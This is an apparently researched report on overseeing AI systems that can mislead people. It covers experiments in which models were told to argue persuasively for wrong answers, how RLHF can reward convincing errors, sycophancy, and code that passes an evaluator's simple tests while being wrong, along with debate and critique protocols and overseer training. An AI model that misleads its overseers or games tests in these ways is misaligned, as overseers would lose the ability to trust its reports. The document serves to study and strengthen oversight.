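Participants then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor," usually a language model, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four chats, a helpful advisor always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one for the wrong answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each chat. The fifth chat measured how much they had come to rely on the advisor.

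In the last chat of the third experiment, each participant discussed the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence (average confidence 95%). The model always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often participants switched from their correct answer to the wrong one.

| Advisor's record in the first four chats | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
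| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

When people learned that the advisor had been wrong four times, most stopped following it. Without feedback, its record made no statistically significant difference (38% versus 48%), so an analyst who never finds out which answers were right may learn little from months of use.

However, all four figures are rates of over-reliance, and feedback on a helpful advisor seems to have raised the rate from 38% to 67%. People had some reason to switch, because they had learned from the feedback that two of their own four confident answers were wrong, while the advisor had been right on all four. But knowing how reliable the advisor was overall didn't help them recognize the one question it got wrong. If the ministry gave its analyst feedback only on recall, where the assistant is right 95% of the time, she might become less likely to catch its mistakes.

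People relied on the advisor even more when they were unsure of their own answers. In the first two experiments, the last chat was about a question that participants had answered with little confidence, and the advisor was right about half the time in that chat. With feedback, 95% followed an advisor that had always been right in earlier chats, and 61% followed one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

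Participants noticed some errors without feedback. During the first four chats of the third experiment, the model changed people's minds 81% of the time when it argued for a right answer and 48% when it argued for a wrong one. But those who had resisted its wrong answers were no more skeptical of it in the last chat. Even people who distrusted the advisor often relied on it. In the first experiment, participants rated the always-wrong advisor 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most still followed it.

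The fourth experiment, in which everyone received feedback, compared GPT-5 with human advisors. Across all five chats, including those in which the advisor agreed with the participant from the start, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's answer 65% of the time. When the advisor and participant disagreed in the first chat, GPT-5 changed the participant's mind 83% of the time and human advisors did so 50% of the time. People therefore had high trust in the model before it had any track record, and Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly lose trust in an AI over time rather than gain it. The human advisors were other participants who had to argue for assigned answers that they might not understand, so the result doesn't suggest that the analyst would trust the assistant over an epidemiologist.

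The experiments probably overstate how easily a real assistant could mislead an overseer. The model was trying to persuade people and always disagreed with them in the last chat, whereas an assistant that makes an honest mistake may back down when questioned. Participants also weren't paid for right answers, and payment made people somewhat more careful in the experiments on saying "I don't know." Five short chats in one session can't show what happens over months, when an overseer may pick up indirect clues about an assistant's accuracy. But persuasion didn't decline across the five chats when participants got no feedback, so there is no sign that more chats without feedback would have helped.

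### Professional experience

Experience in the subject may protect an overseer better than experience with the AI. The best evidence comes from radiology. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong AI suggestions misled very experienced radiologists less than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists with moderate experience did only five points better than inexperienced ones, so most of the benefit came late in a career.

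Experience made a clearer difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an experiment with nine readers of brain scans. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI but only 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each figure comes from only 30 readings. In the X-ray study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered qualified radiographers' accuracy by 4.3 points, less than half the students' loss.

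Experts can also reject good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examined images of Barrett's esophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis. Non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a mistake after a correct suggestion, and experts were more likely to abandon a correct diagnosis that the AI agreed with. Experienced staff who ignore an AI can miss a large gain in accuracy. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases with AI assistance.

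An overseer may judge a case correctly and still defer to an AI about what to do. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave wrong estimates of cancer risk to doctors training in breast imaging. In 19.4% of the cases that they had categorized correctly, the doctors changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI. They chose the right plan despite a wrong category in only 4.3% of evaluations. The ministry's analyst might similarly notice that the districts had volunteered and still approve the reminders. A test of overseers should therefore ask for their final decision as well as whether the AI's answer contains an error.

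It would be better for the ministry to give candidates a sample of the assistant's real answers, and choose those who can best tell the right ones from the wrong ones, than to ask candidates how expert they are. Jones and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at first, but were no better at resisting the advisor. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced," so the finding may not apply to real specialists. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about enjoying effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but only by about four percentage points per standard deviation, which is too small to be much use in hiring.

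### Courses on AI

Many organizations send staff on a general course about AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate output critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases.

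About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), averaged over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the difference on the other three was about 28 points.

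Physicians were therefore still vulnerable to wrong advice after twenty hours of training. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, and physicians without the training might have done even worse.

People who consider themselves knowledgeable about AI may be worse at judging their own work with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 law school admission problems with ChatGPT's help. Participants scored about three points higher than people who had worked without AI in an earlier study, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire were more confident and assessed themselves less accurately. A second study of 452 people, which offered a bonus for accurate self-assessment, found the same pattern.

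These studies don't show that courses make people overconfident. The questionnaire asked people to rate their own AI literacy, so people who generally think highly of themselves could have scored high on it and also overestimated their results. Participants also estimated their own scores, not the chance that ChatGPT was right. The finding is still a good reason not to choose overseers for their confidence with AI. People can also use AI often without getting practice at checking its answers. Most participants rarely sent ChatGPT more than one prompt per question, and often just pasted in the problem and accepted the answer, according to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an account of the work by the Finnish research institute HIIT.

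Practical exercises may do more than lectures. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Students learned how language models work and why they fail. In small groups, they then predicted whether a given prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, they used a chatbot to solve six science problems unlike those in the workshop. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these left out important information.

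| | No workshop (40 students) | Workshop (76 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor prompts accepted | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Good prompts accepted | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Ability to tell good prompts from poor ones (d′) | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Final score (of 20) | 10.3 | 11.4 |

Students who had attended the workshop accepted fewer poor prompts, but they showed no statistically significant advantage in telling good prompts from poor ones (d′), so they may mainly have become more willing to reject prompts of any kind. Their judgments of whether the chatbot's answers were correct did become more sensitive to the quality of the prompt. The school timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed from the start. Clerc and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru, in which a short AI literacy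 course didn't reduce over-reliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT.

### Why general suspicion isn't enough

A course can change how suspicious overseers are of AI in general, how much they know about a particular system's strengths and weaknesses, and how well they check an argument. There is little evidence that teaching suspicion works, although ministries may be tempted to do it because it takes only a few minutes. Jones and colleagues told participants that the advisor "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically. When they got no feedback, 89% still followed an advisor that had always been wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice about chest X-rays even though the researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

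If the analyst does learn to be suspicious, her suspicion should carry over to new tasks and models, because it doesn't depend on their details. For the same reason, it would also make her doubt the assistant's recall, which is usually right, just as the general warning made her reject sound reasoning more often.

Suspicion can also do harm when people don't know how to act on it. In the study by Clerc and colleagues, students who had missed the workshop scored about 4.3 points lower out of 20 when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they used it. Students who had attended showed no such loss.

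### Teaching where one system fails

An overseer who knows where a system tends to fail can limit their suspicion to those areas. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, studied how to teach people where a system fails, which some researchers call onboarding. Researchers collect questions the system has answered and look for groups of questions on which it often fails. They then describe each group in plain words, such as "linear equations in one variable," and teach people to avoid using the system for questions that fit the description.

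A group is worth teaching if it accounts for many of the system's errors and the system is often wrong on it. Stringham and colleagues measure these with two quantities:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{wrong answers in the group}}{\text{all wrong answers}} \qquad \text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{wrong answers in the group}}{\text{right answers in the group}}$$

In the ministry's test, the assistant made 5 errors on 100 recall items and 30 on 100 reasoning items. The group "reasoning questions" therefore contains 30 of the 35 errors, a coverage of 86%, but its error ratio is only 0.43, with 30 wrong answers to 70 right ones. If the analyst rejected every answer in the group, she would lose 70 right answers to stop 30 wrong ones. Suppose that 20 of the reasoning items concern programs that people or districts chose to join, and that the assistant is wrong on 14 of them. This smaller group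 has a coverage of only 40% (14/35), but its error ratio is about 2.3 (14/6).

If she rejected those 20 answers without checking their arguments and accepted the other 80, she would make 78 correct decisions on the reasoning items, up from 69 now. Her d′ would rise from 0.44 to about 1.28. But she would reject six sound answers and accept the remaining 16 errors.

In an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, teaching people GPT-3.5's failure patterns did not help them answer exam questions more accurately with it. Stringham and colleagues suspected this was partly because the study measured accuracy, and someone may realize that the AI is likely to be wrong without knowing the right answer. They repeated the teaching with 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and asked only whether they would use the AI for each question. After training, 18 of the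 20 were better at predicting where it would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). This test suits overseers who can pass doubtful answers to an expert instead of solving the problem themselves.

The evidence for onboarding is still weak. Participants answered the same 20 questions before and after the training, with no untrained group for comparison, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions twice. Their predictions also became less accurate in four subjects. On moral scenarios, for example, accuracy fell from 64% to 12%. Stringham and colleagues found that people had applied some descriptions to questions that didn't clearly fit them. People may therefore misapply what they know about a system's weaknesses, even on similar tasks.

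Knowledge of one model's failure patterns may also transfer badly to other models. Stringham and colleagues looked for groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5 in a set of school math problems covering 49 skills. GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. An overseer who had memorized GPT-3.5's weak points would have doubted GPT-4o on skills where it had improved. Even knowing GPT-4o's one weak point would have given no warning of nearly 90% of its errors. If better models' errors are more scattered, as they were here, failure patterns will become less useful as models improve.

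For staff who need less detail, Ibrahim and colleagues propose plain summaries of how well a system is likely to perform, because a benchmark score of 85% means little to most users. The ministry could write such a summary from its own profile, with separate figures for recall and reasoning. Staff might also learn these distinctions from feedback, as participants did in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues.

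### Teaching people to check an argument

Skill at checking should transfer more widely than knowledge of a profile. An analyst who has learned to ask how districts entered a pilot can ask it of any assistant or human colleague. Researchers haven't directly tested whether such training carries over from one model version to the next. The closest evidence that it carries over to new tasks comes from the workshop by Clerc and colleagues, where students practiced on one set of subjects and improved on another. But the students mostly practiced judging prompts, and they took the test only two days later.

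Practice may help even without a formal course, as DeepMind's more practiced raters were more accurate when working without assistance. But being told the right answer is probably not enough. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants saw the correct answer after each of four chats. On the fifth question, 51% were right before talking to the advisor and 47% afterwards. The feedback taught them something about the advisor, but not how to find the flaw in its argument.

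Subject knowledge gives limited protection. Jones and colleagues combined their experiments and estimated that the model could talk people out of a right answer 82% of the time when they were 50% confident and 60% of the time when they were 90% confident. Confidence is also a poor guide to knowledge on questions like these, because 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Someone who learns to stand firm whenever she feels sure would therefore also defend many mistakes.

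Overseers may need training in resisting persuasion as well as in logic. In the same experiments, a model that flattered the participant in its first message was more likely to succeed. Flattery was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the success. A training course could still show people the same weak argument with and without compliments and ask whether their opinion of it changed.

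### A training procedure

The ministry can teach overseers the AI system's strengths and weaknesses and have them practise checking its work. No study has tested the whole procedure below, and the evidence for its parts varies.

1. Collect about 60 of the assistant's real answers that experts have already checked, half of them recall and half reasoning, with errors as common as in real work. Tell the analyst which kind each question is. This mix is inferred from the results of Jones and colleagues, in which a perfect record made people more likely to follow a later error.

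2. Before she sees each answer, ask her how likely the assistant is to get the question right. After she reads it, ask her again, and have her accept or reject it. The first prediction measures what she knows about the profile, and any improvement in the second shows whether reading the argument helped her. Predicting first was part of the workshop by Clerc and colleagues, but they didn't test it separately from the other exercises.

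3. Immediately tell her whether the answer was right. This is the best-tested step, since Jones and colleagues randomly assigned feedback and found that people adjusted to an advisor's record only when they received it. If the answer was wrong, also show her the flaw. That addition is inferred from how little participants seem to have learned from the correct answer alone.

4. After the set, compare her predictions with the results for each kind of question, so that she can see where she trusted the assistant too much. Then teach her two or three failure patterns, with examples that fit each one and examples that only look as if they do. Stringham and colleagues tested teaching the patterns, in a small study without a control group. The misleading examples are an untested way to prevent the mistakes their participants made.

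5. Give her a second set of about 40 reasoning items, half of them flawed, and tell her that errors are more common than usual. Use matched pairs, such as the volunteer and lottery versions of the pilot report. For each item, she should name the flaw, if there is one, and decide what the ministry should do. This step is inferred, partly from the doctors who categorized scans correctly but followed the AI's wrong advice about treatment.

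6. Test her a few weeks later on new items without feedback, including some kinds of question that she didn't practice. Train half of the staff first and test everyone, so that the untrained half shows how much people improve without the course. Score it in the same way as the ministry's earlier test. The delay matters because most of the studies measured effects within two days.

7. Continue giving feedback during ordinary work. The ministry can reveal the results of some of the verified answers hidden in her queue while keeping others secret for measurement. The experiments support feedback in general, but nobody has tested how often an overseer needs it.

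8. When the developer updates the model, rerun the profile before telling staff what has changed. Then repeat the first three steps with about 20 items, including questions that the old version got wrong and the new one gets right. Otherwise staff may go on rejecting good answers because of what they learned about the old version. The differences between models that Stringham and colleagues found make this a sensible precaution, but they didn't retrain anyone after an update.

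The procedure works less well for questions of judgment, because there is no correct answer to reveal. If the analyst has to choose between reminders and mobile clinics, the ministry can still tell her whether she missed a planted flaw. It can also show her which option several experienced colleagues chose, and why. That may teach her to consider things she had overlooked, but also to repeat her colleagues' mistakes.

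## What misplaced trust does to training on human feedback

When the ministry's analyst approves a flawed recommendation, the ministry makes one bad decision. If the assistant's developer collects her verdicts and trains its next model on them, her mistake can affect everyone who uses that model. Developers commonly train models this way, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

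### How approval becomes a reward

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes the usual steps of training on human feedback. Raters see a question with two answers and choose the one they prefer. The developer trains the main model to imitate the chosen answers, then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict raters' choices by giving each answer a score, called its reward. Finally, the main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the main model from moving too far from where it started.

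The reward model learns from the overseer's choices between answers, not from the truth, so if she often picks wrong answers that sound right, it learns to give such answers high scores. Training then pushes the main model toward high-scoring answers, usually without anyone checking whether they are correct.

Reward models typically convert preferences into scores with this formula, where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rewards of the two answers:

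$$P(\text{raters prefer answer 1}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If raters prefer the first answer 60% of the time, its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training can turn this slight preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze an idealized version of RLHF, in which training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by:

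$$e^{\beta (r_1 - r_2)}$$

Here *β* is how hard the developer pushes the model towards high rewards. Suppose the analyst writes that the pilot proves reminders work, and before training the model is equally likely to agree or to point out that districts volunteered. If raters prefer agreement 60% of the time, the model will agree 60% of the time after training with *β* at 1, and 88% of the time with *β* at 5.

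### Why a less accurate system can win

Suppose a developer compares two systems by how often overseers approve their answers. System A is right 70% of the time, and overseers accept 40% of its wrong answers. System B is right 68% of the time, but its wrong answers are more convincing and overseers accept 80% of them. They accept 90% of right answers from either system. Out of 1,000 answers:

| | System A | System B |
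|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 680 |
| Right answers approved | 630 | 612 |
| Wrong answers approved | 120 | 256 |
| All answers approved | 750 | 868 |

Approval is 75% for A and 86.8% for B, so a developer who rewards approval will favor B, the less accurate system. A would have to be right 93.6% of the time to match B's approval without making its own errors more convincing.

RLHF usually adjusts one model in many small steps instead of choosing between two finished ones, but the same incentive applies at each step. In the symbols used earlier for accuracy (*q*) and for the shares of right and wrong answers accepted (*H* and *F*):

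$$\text{approval} = qH + (1 - q)F$$

On reasoning questions, the analyst approves 90% of the assistant's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Since 70% of its answers are right, she approves 87% overall. If the assistant's accuracy rose to 80%, her approval would rise only to 88%. If its accuracy stayed the same but its wrong answers became as convincing as its right ones, her approval would rise to 90%. Training on her approval would therefore do little to improve accuracy.

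### The first direct demonstration, and its flaws

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small open models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a two-option question about a long story and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

For the questions, they tried one reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. For programming, the reward depended only on whether each program passed its two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

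The evaluators were 35 freelancers experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 students experienced in programming. They judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes for each program.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
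| Change in approval (points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares errors on the same questions. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF and tested them slightly more, so they hadn't become lazier.

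The wrong answers had become harder to catch. Arguments contradicted themselves less, and their invented evidence was more believable. Some had subtle causal fallacies, while the earlier model's were obvious. Programs became harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests more often. In one example, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

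However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the question-answering experiments. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of questions became unanswerable. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

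Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. They also used a newer main model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two experiments. The code for the programming experiment had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be surprised if such faults explained most of that experiment's result.

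In a reply published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team say that cutting long inputs is common in training software, and that they withheld the story to imitate raters who have no time to read it.

The question-answering results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. They better illustrate what can happen when neither the model nor the reward model has the information needed to find the right answer. This also happens in real work. A rater who sees the argument about reminders but not how districts joined the pilot has the same problem as the reward model that never saw the story.

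Evidence from other small models is also hard to interpret. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju found that accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell by an average of 25% after RLHF, but most of the drop came when the models learned to imitate the chosen answers, before any reward was used.

### What raters prefer

If raters favor a feature of an answer that has little to do with its correctness, training can reward that feature directly. Length is the best-documented example. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues estimated how several features of an answer affected votes on Chatbot Arena. Length had more than five times the effect of any other feature, including headings, lists, emojis and tone. Tone still mattered somewhat, with very positive answers beating neutral ones 64% of the time.

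Experts may also prefer longer answers. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers evaluate legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written to three different standards. When lawyers compared two pieces, they preferred the one written to the higher standard 66.9% of the time, about 17 points better than chance. The better pieces were usually longer, so the researchers regenerated the lower-quality ones to reverse which piece in each pair was longer, then asked for 300 new comparisons. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance, which leaves about 6 of the 17 points. The effect of length isn't all bias, though, because thorough legal work often has to be long.

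Scoring each piece against a checklist written by legal experts didn't help. The higher-quality piece received the better score only 54.2% of the time, and scoring took more than twice as long as comparing. A developer who replaced preferences with checklists might therefore get a less informative reward, although a checklist shows why a piece scored well.

The preference for length varies in strength. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a modest preference for longer answers in its data, and little effect of politeness or positive tone. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer, and that preference was negatively related to the qualities that matter most for safety.

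There is less evidence on confidence. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a cautious, accurate one, so training teaches models to assert things. That would fit Steyvers and colleagues' finding that people believe more confident wording, but the paper has no new measurements. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured models before and after RLHF. The share of answers with a top rating rose to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and misleading use of true statements became more common.

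Raters may also reward agreement. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models scored agreement higher on about 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had another model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the model agree with the mistake more often on the questions where agreement scored higher, and correct it more often on the rest. Optimizing for human preferences can therefore also improve honesty.

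Using AI judges doesn't reliably remove these preferences. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave AI judges pairs of answers in which one was a version of the other, padded without adding facts. Three of the judges tended to prefer the padded version, even though they were good at recognizing when a longer answer was more complete.

### Adjusting for style

One remedy is to estimate how much style affects votes and subtract it. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, did this for the site's ranking of models. For length alone, their method amounts to:

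$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = (s_A - s_B) + \gamma\,\frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}$$

Here *s* is a model's strength, *L* is the length of its answer, and *γ* is the effect of length on votes. Without the last term, a model that wins by writing more looks stronger than it is. Adjusting for length and formatting moved GPT-4o-mini below most leading models of the time and moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet up.

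Developers have an incentive to exploit a ranking that isn't adjusted for style and tone. In 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model in Arena's ranking that it had customized for human preference. Arena said that Meta should have made the customization clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). The version dropped in rank when Chen, Chiang and colleagues adjusted for style and tone.

Corrections for bias have to change with how people vote. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site stopped adjusting its ranking of search tools for style by default, because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 the site began correcting some votes for two more biases, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model had written earlier parts of the conversation. Its newer ranking of AI agents relies less on votes and more on what users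 do, such as downloading a file or asking for another attempt.

A style adjustment can also remove too much, since a longer answer may be better because it covers more. It can correct only for features someone has thought to measure. The argument about reminders would keep its high score, because it was neither longer nor more cheerful than a sound argument would have been.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that, in their idealized setting, the right penalty stops training from increasing such agreement while changing the model as little as possible. But applying the penalty requires knowing that the belief is false, and the overseer may not know this.

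### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can train a system without human approval. A program compares the answer to a math problem with the known solution, runs tests on a piece of code, or checks each step of a formal proof, and rewards only answers that pass. A perfect check accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, so system A would score 70% and system B 68%, and training would favor A.

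In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model on grade-school math problems, using its own judgments of whether its answers were correct as the reward. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When the model was instead rewarded for matching the known answer, approval didn't become inflated and accuracy rose by about three points. Zhou had prevented the model from reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low. With ordinary reasoning, the gap between approval and accuracy was only about 9 to 13 points, partly because the model made few errors that it could wrongly approve.

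Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. A panel of three models from different developers, which accepted an answer only if all three approved it, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging reduced its acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. But this works only if the judge can solve the task itself and has an exact answer to compare.

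In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on an AI evaluator's verdicts improved at first, but its accuracy later collapsed while its reward kept rising. Including known answers for as few as 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

Rewards based on checkable answers help explain why frontier systems have become so good at mathematics and code. A model can attempt the same problem thousands of times, and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to a correct result, even if no overseer could have followed it. A wrong answer gets no reward, however persuasive it is, so the model can keep improving even when its overseers can no longer judge its work.

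An automatic check can still reward wrong answers if it doesn't test enough. Wen and colleagues used an automatic reward for programming, and their model learned to write wrong programs that passed simple tests. When they rewarded passing all the tests instead, correctness improved and wrong programs misled evaluators far less often. On the story questions, rewarding only the correct choice, and not the explanation, also improved accuracy, but the explanations were often unconvincing and left evaluators unsure.

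No comparable check exists for choosing between reminders and mobile clinics, or between the research proposals in *TASTE*. A developer could wait for the results of such decisions, but they may take years, and a good decision can turn out badly. Training for these tasks therefore still depends on human approval, or on AI judges that imitate it. Skills learned from mathematics may partly carry over, but a model's success on checkable problems is poor evidence that its training has rewarded good judgment.

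### Feedback from the ministry

The ministry should find out whether the developer trains on verdicts from ministry staff. If so, the ministry could share only verdicts on answers that experts have verified. It could also have someone other than the asker rate each answer. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that people may reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions, because they share the mistakes in those questions.

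When the ministry retests the assistant after an update, it should also compare how often staff approve its answers with how often the answers are right. The difference is 5 points for system A and 18.8 for system B. If approval rises after an update but accuracy doesn't, staff are accepting more wrong answers, and the ministry shouldn't treat the rise as a sign that the assistant has improved.

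## Debate and other protocols for overseers who can be misled

A better display gives the ministry's analyst more to read, but if she can't find the flaw in an argument, she still has to judge it by whether the assistant seems competent. An oversight protocol sets rules for who argues, who may object and what the overseer has to decide. Suppose a second AI objects that the districts in the pilot volunteered. The analyst can ask the first AI for those districts' uptake before the reminders began, then decide whether the first AI's conclusion still holds. She may be able to judge that one step of the argument without knowing how competent either AI is in general.

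One talk on this research, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, describes the goal as having a person fully understand why an answer is correct, with AI only as a tool for getting there. Showing someone written arguments for and against an answer is a step towards this, but a fixed text can't respond to her questions.

### How the protocols work

In consultancy, the simplest protocol, one AI (the consultant) argues for an answer and the overseer (usually called the judge) asks it questions. This is close to how people ordinarily use a chatbot. Experimenters typically make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, and use the results as a baseline for other protocols.

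Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposing answers, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the AI that wins. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In some versions, the debaters narrow their dispute in each round. Suppose they disagree about the total of 1,024 district figures. The first debater states a total for each half of the list, and the second says which total is wrong. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after ten rounds only one figure is left, which the judge can look up.

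*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one AI that writes a large change to a program and another that claims a particular function returns the wrong value. The two AIs trace the disagreement to a single call to a software library, then to whether the library's documentation matches the version in use. A person can check the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

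Using an AI critic takes less computation than a debate. One AI answers, another says whether it agrees and why, and the overseer decides. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites studies by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024), in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but the critics sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticize, so better critics don't guarantee easier oversight.

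Stepwise checking splits an argument into steps and checks each one separately. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. A step can look sound to someone who doesn't know how the rest of the argument depends on it.

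Researchers can test all these protocols by sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues used when they gave people a chat assistant for hard exam questions. Non-experts oversee an AI that is more capable than they are but less capable than the experts who supply the reference answers. A protocol succeeds if it brings the non-experts' answers close to the reference answers without the experts' help.

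### Experiments with human judges

The early results were mixed. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges who couldn't see the passage, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

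*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent set of experiments. Across five experiments, 507 people each judged one dispute about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft or images of black holes. They chose between a true and a false statement and rated their confidence, then read a debate or questioned a consultant. In most of the experiments, they then answered the same question again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

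| Protocol | Correct before | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subject | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AIs | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then majority vote of three people | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

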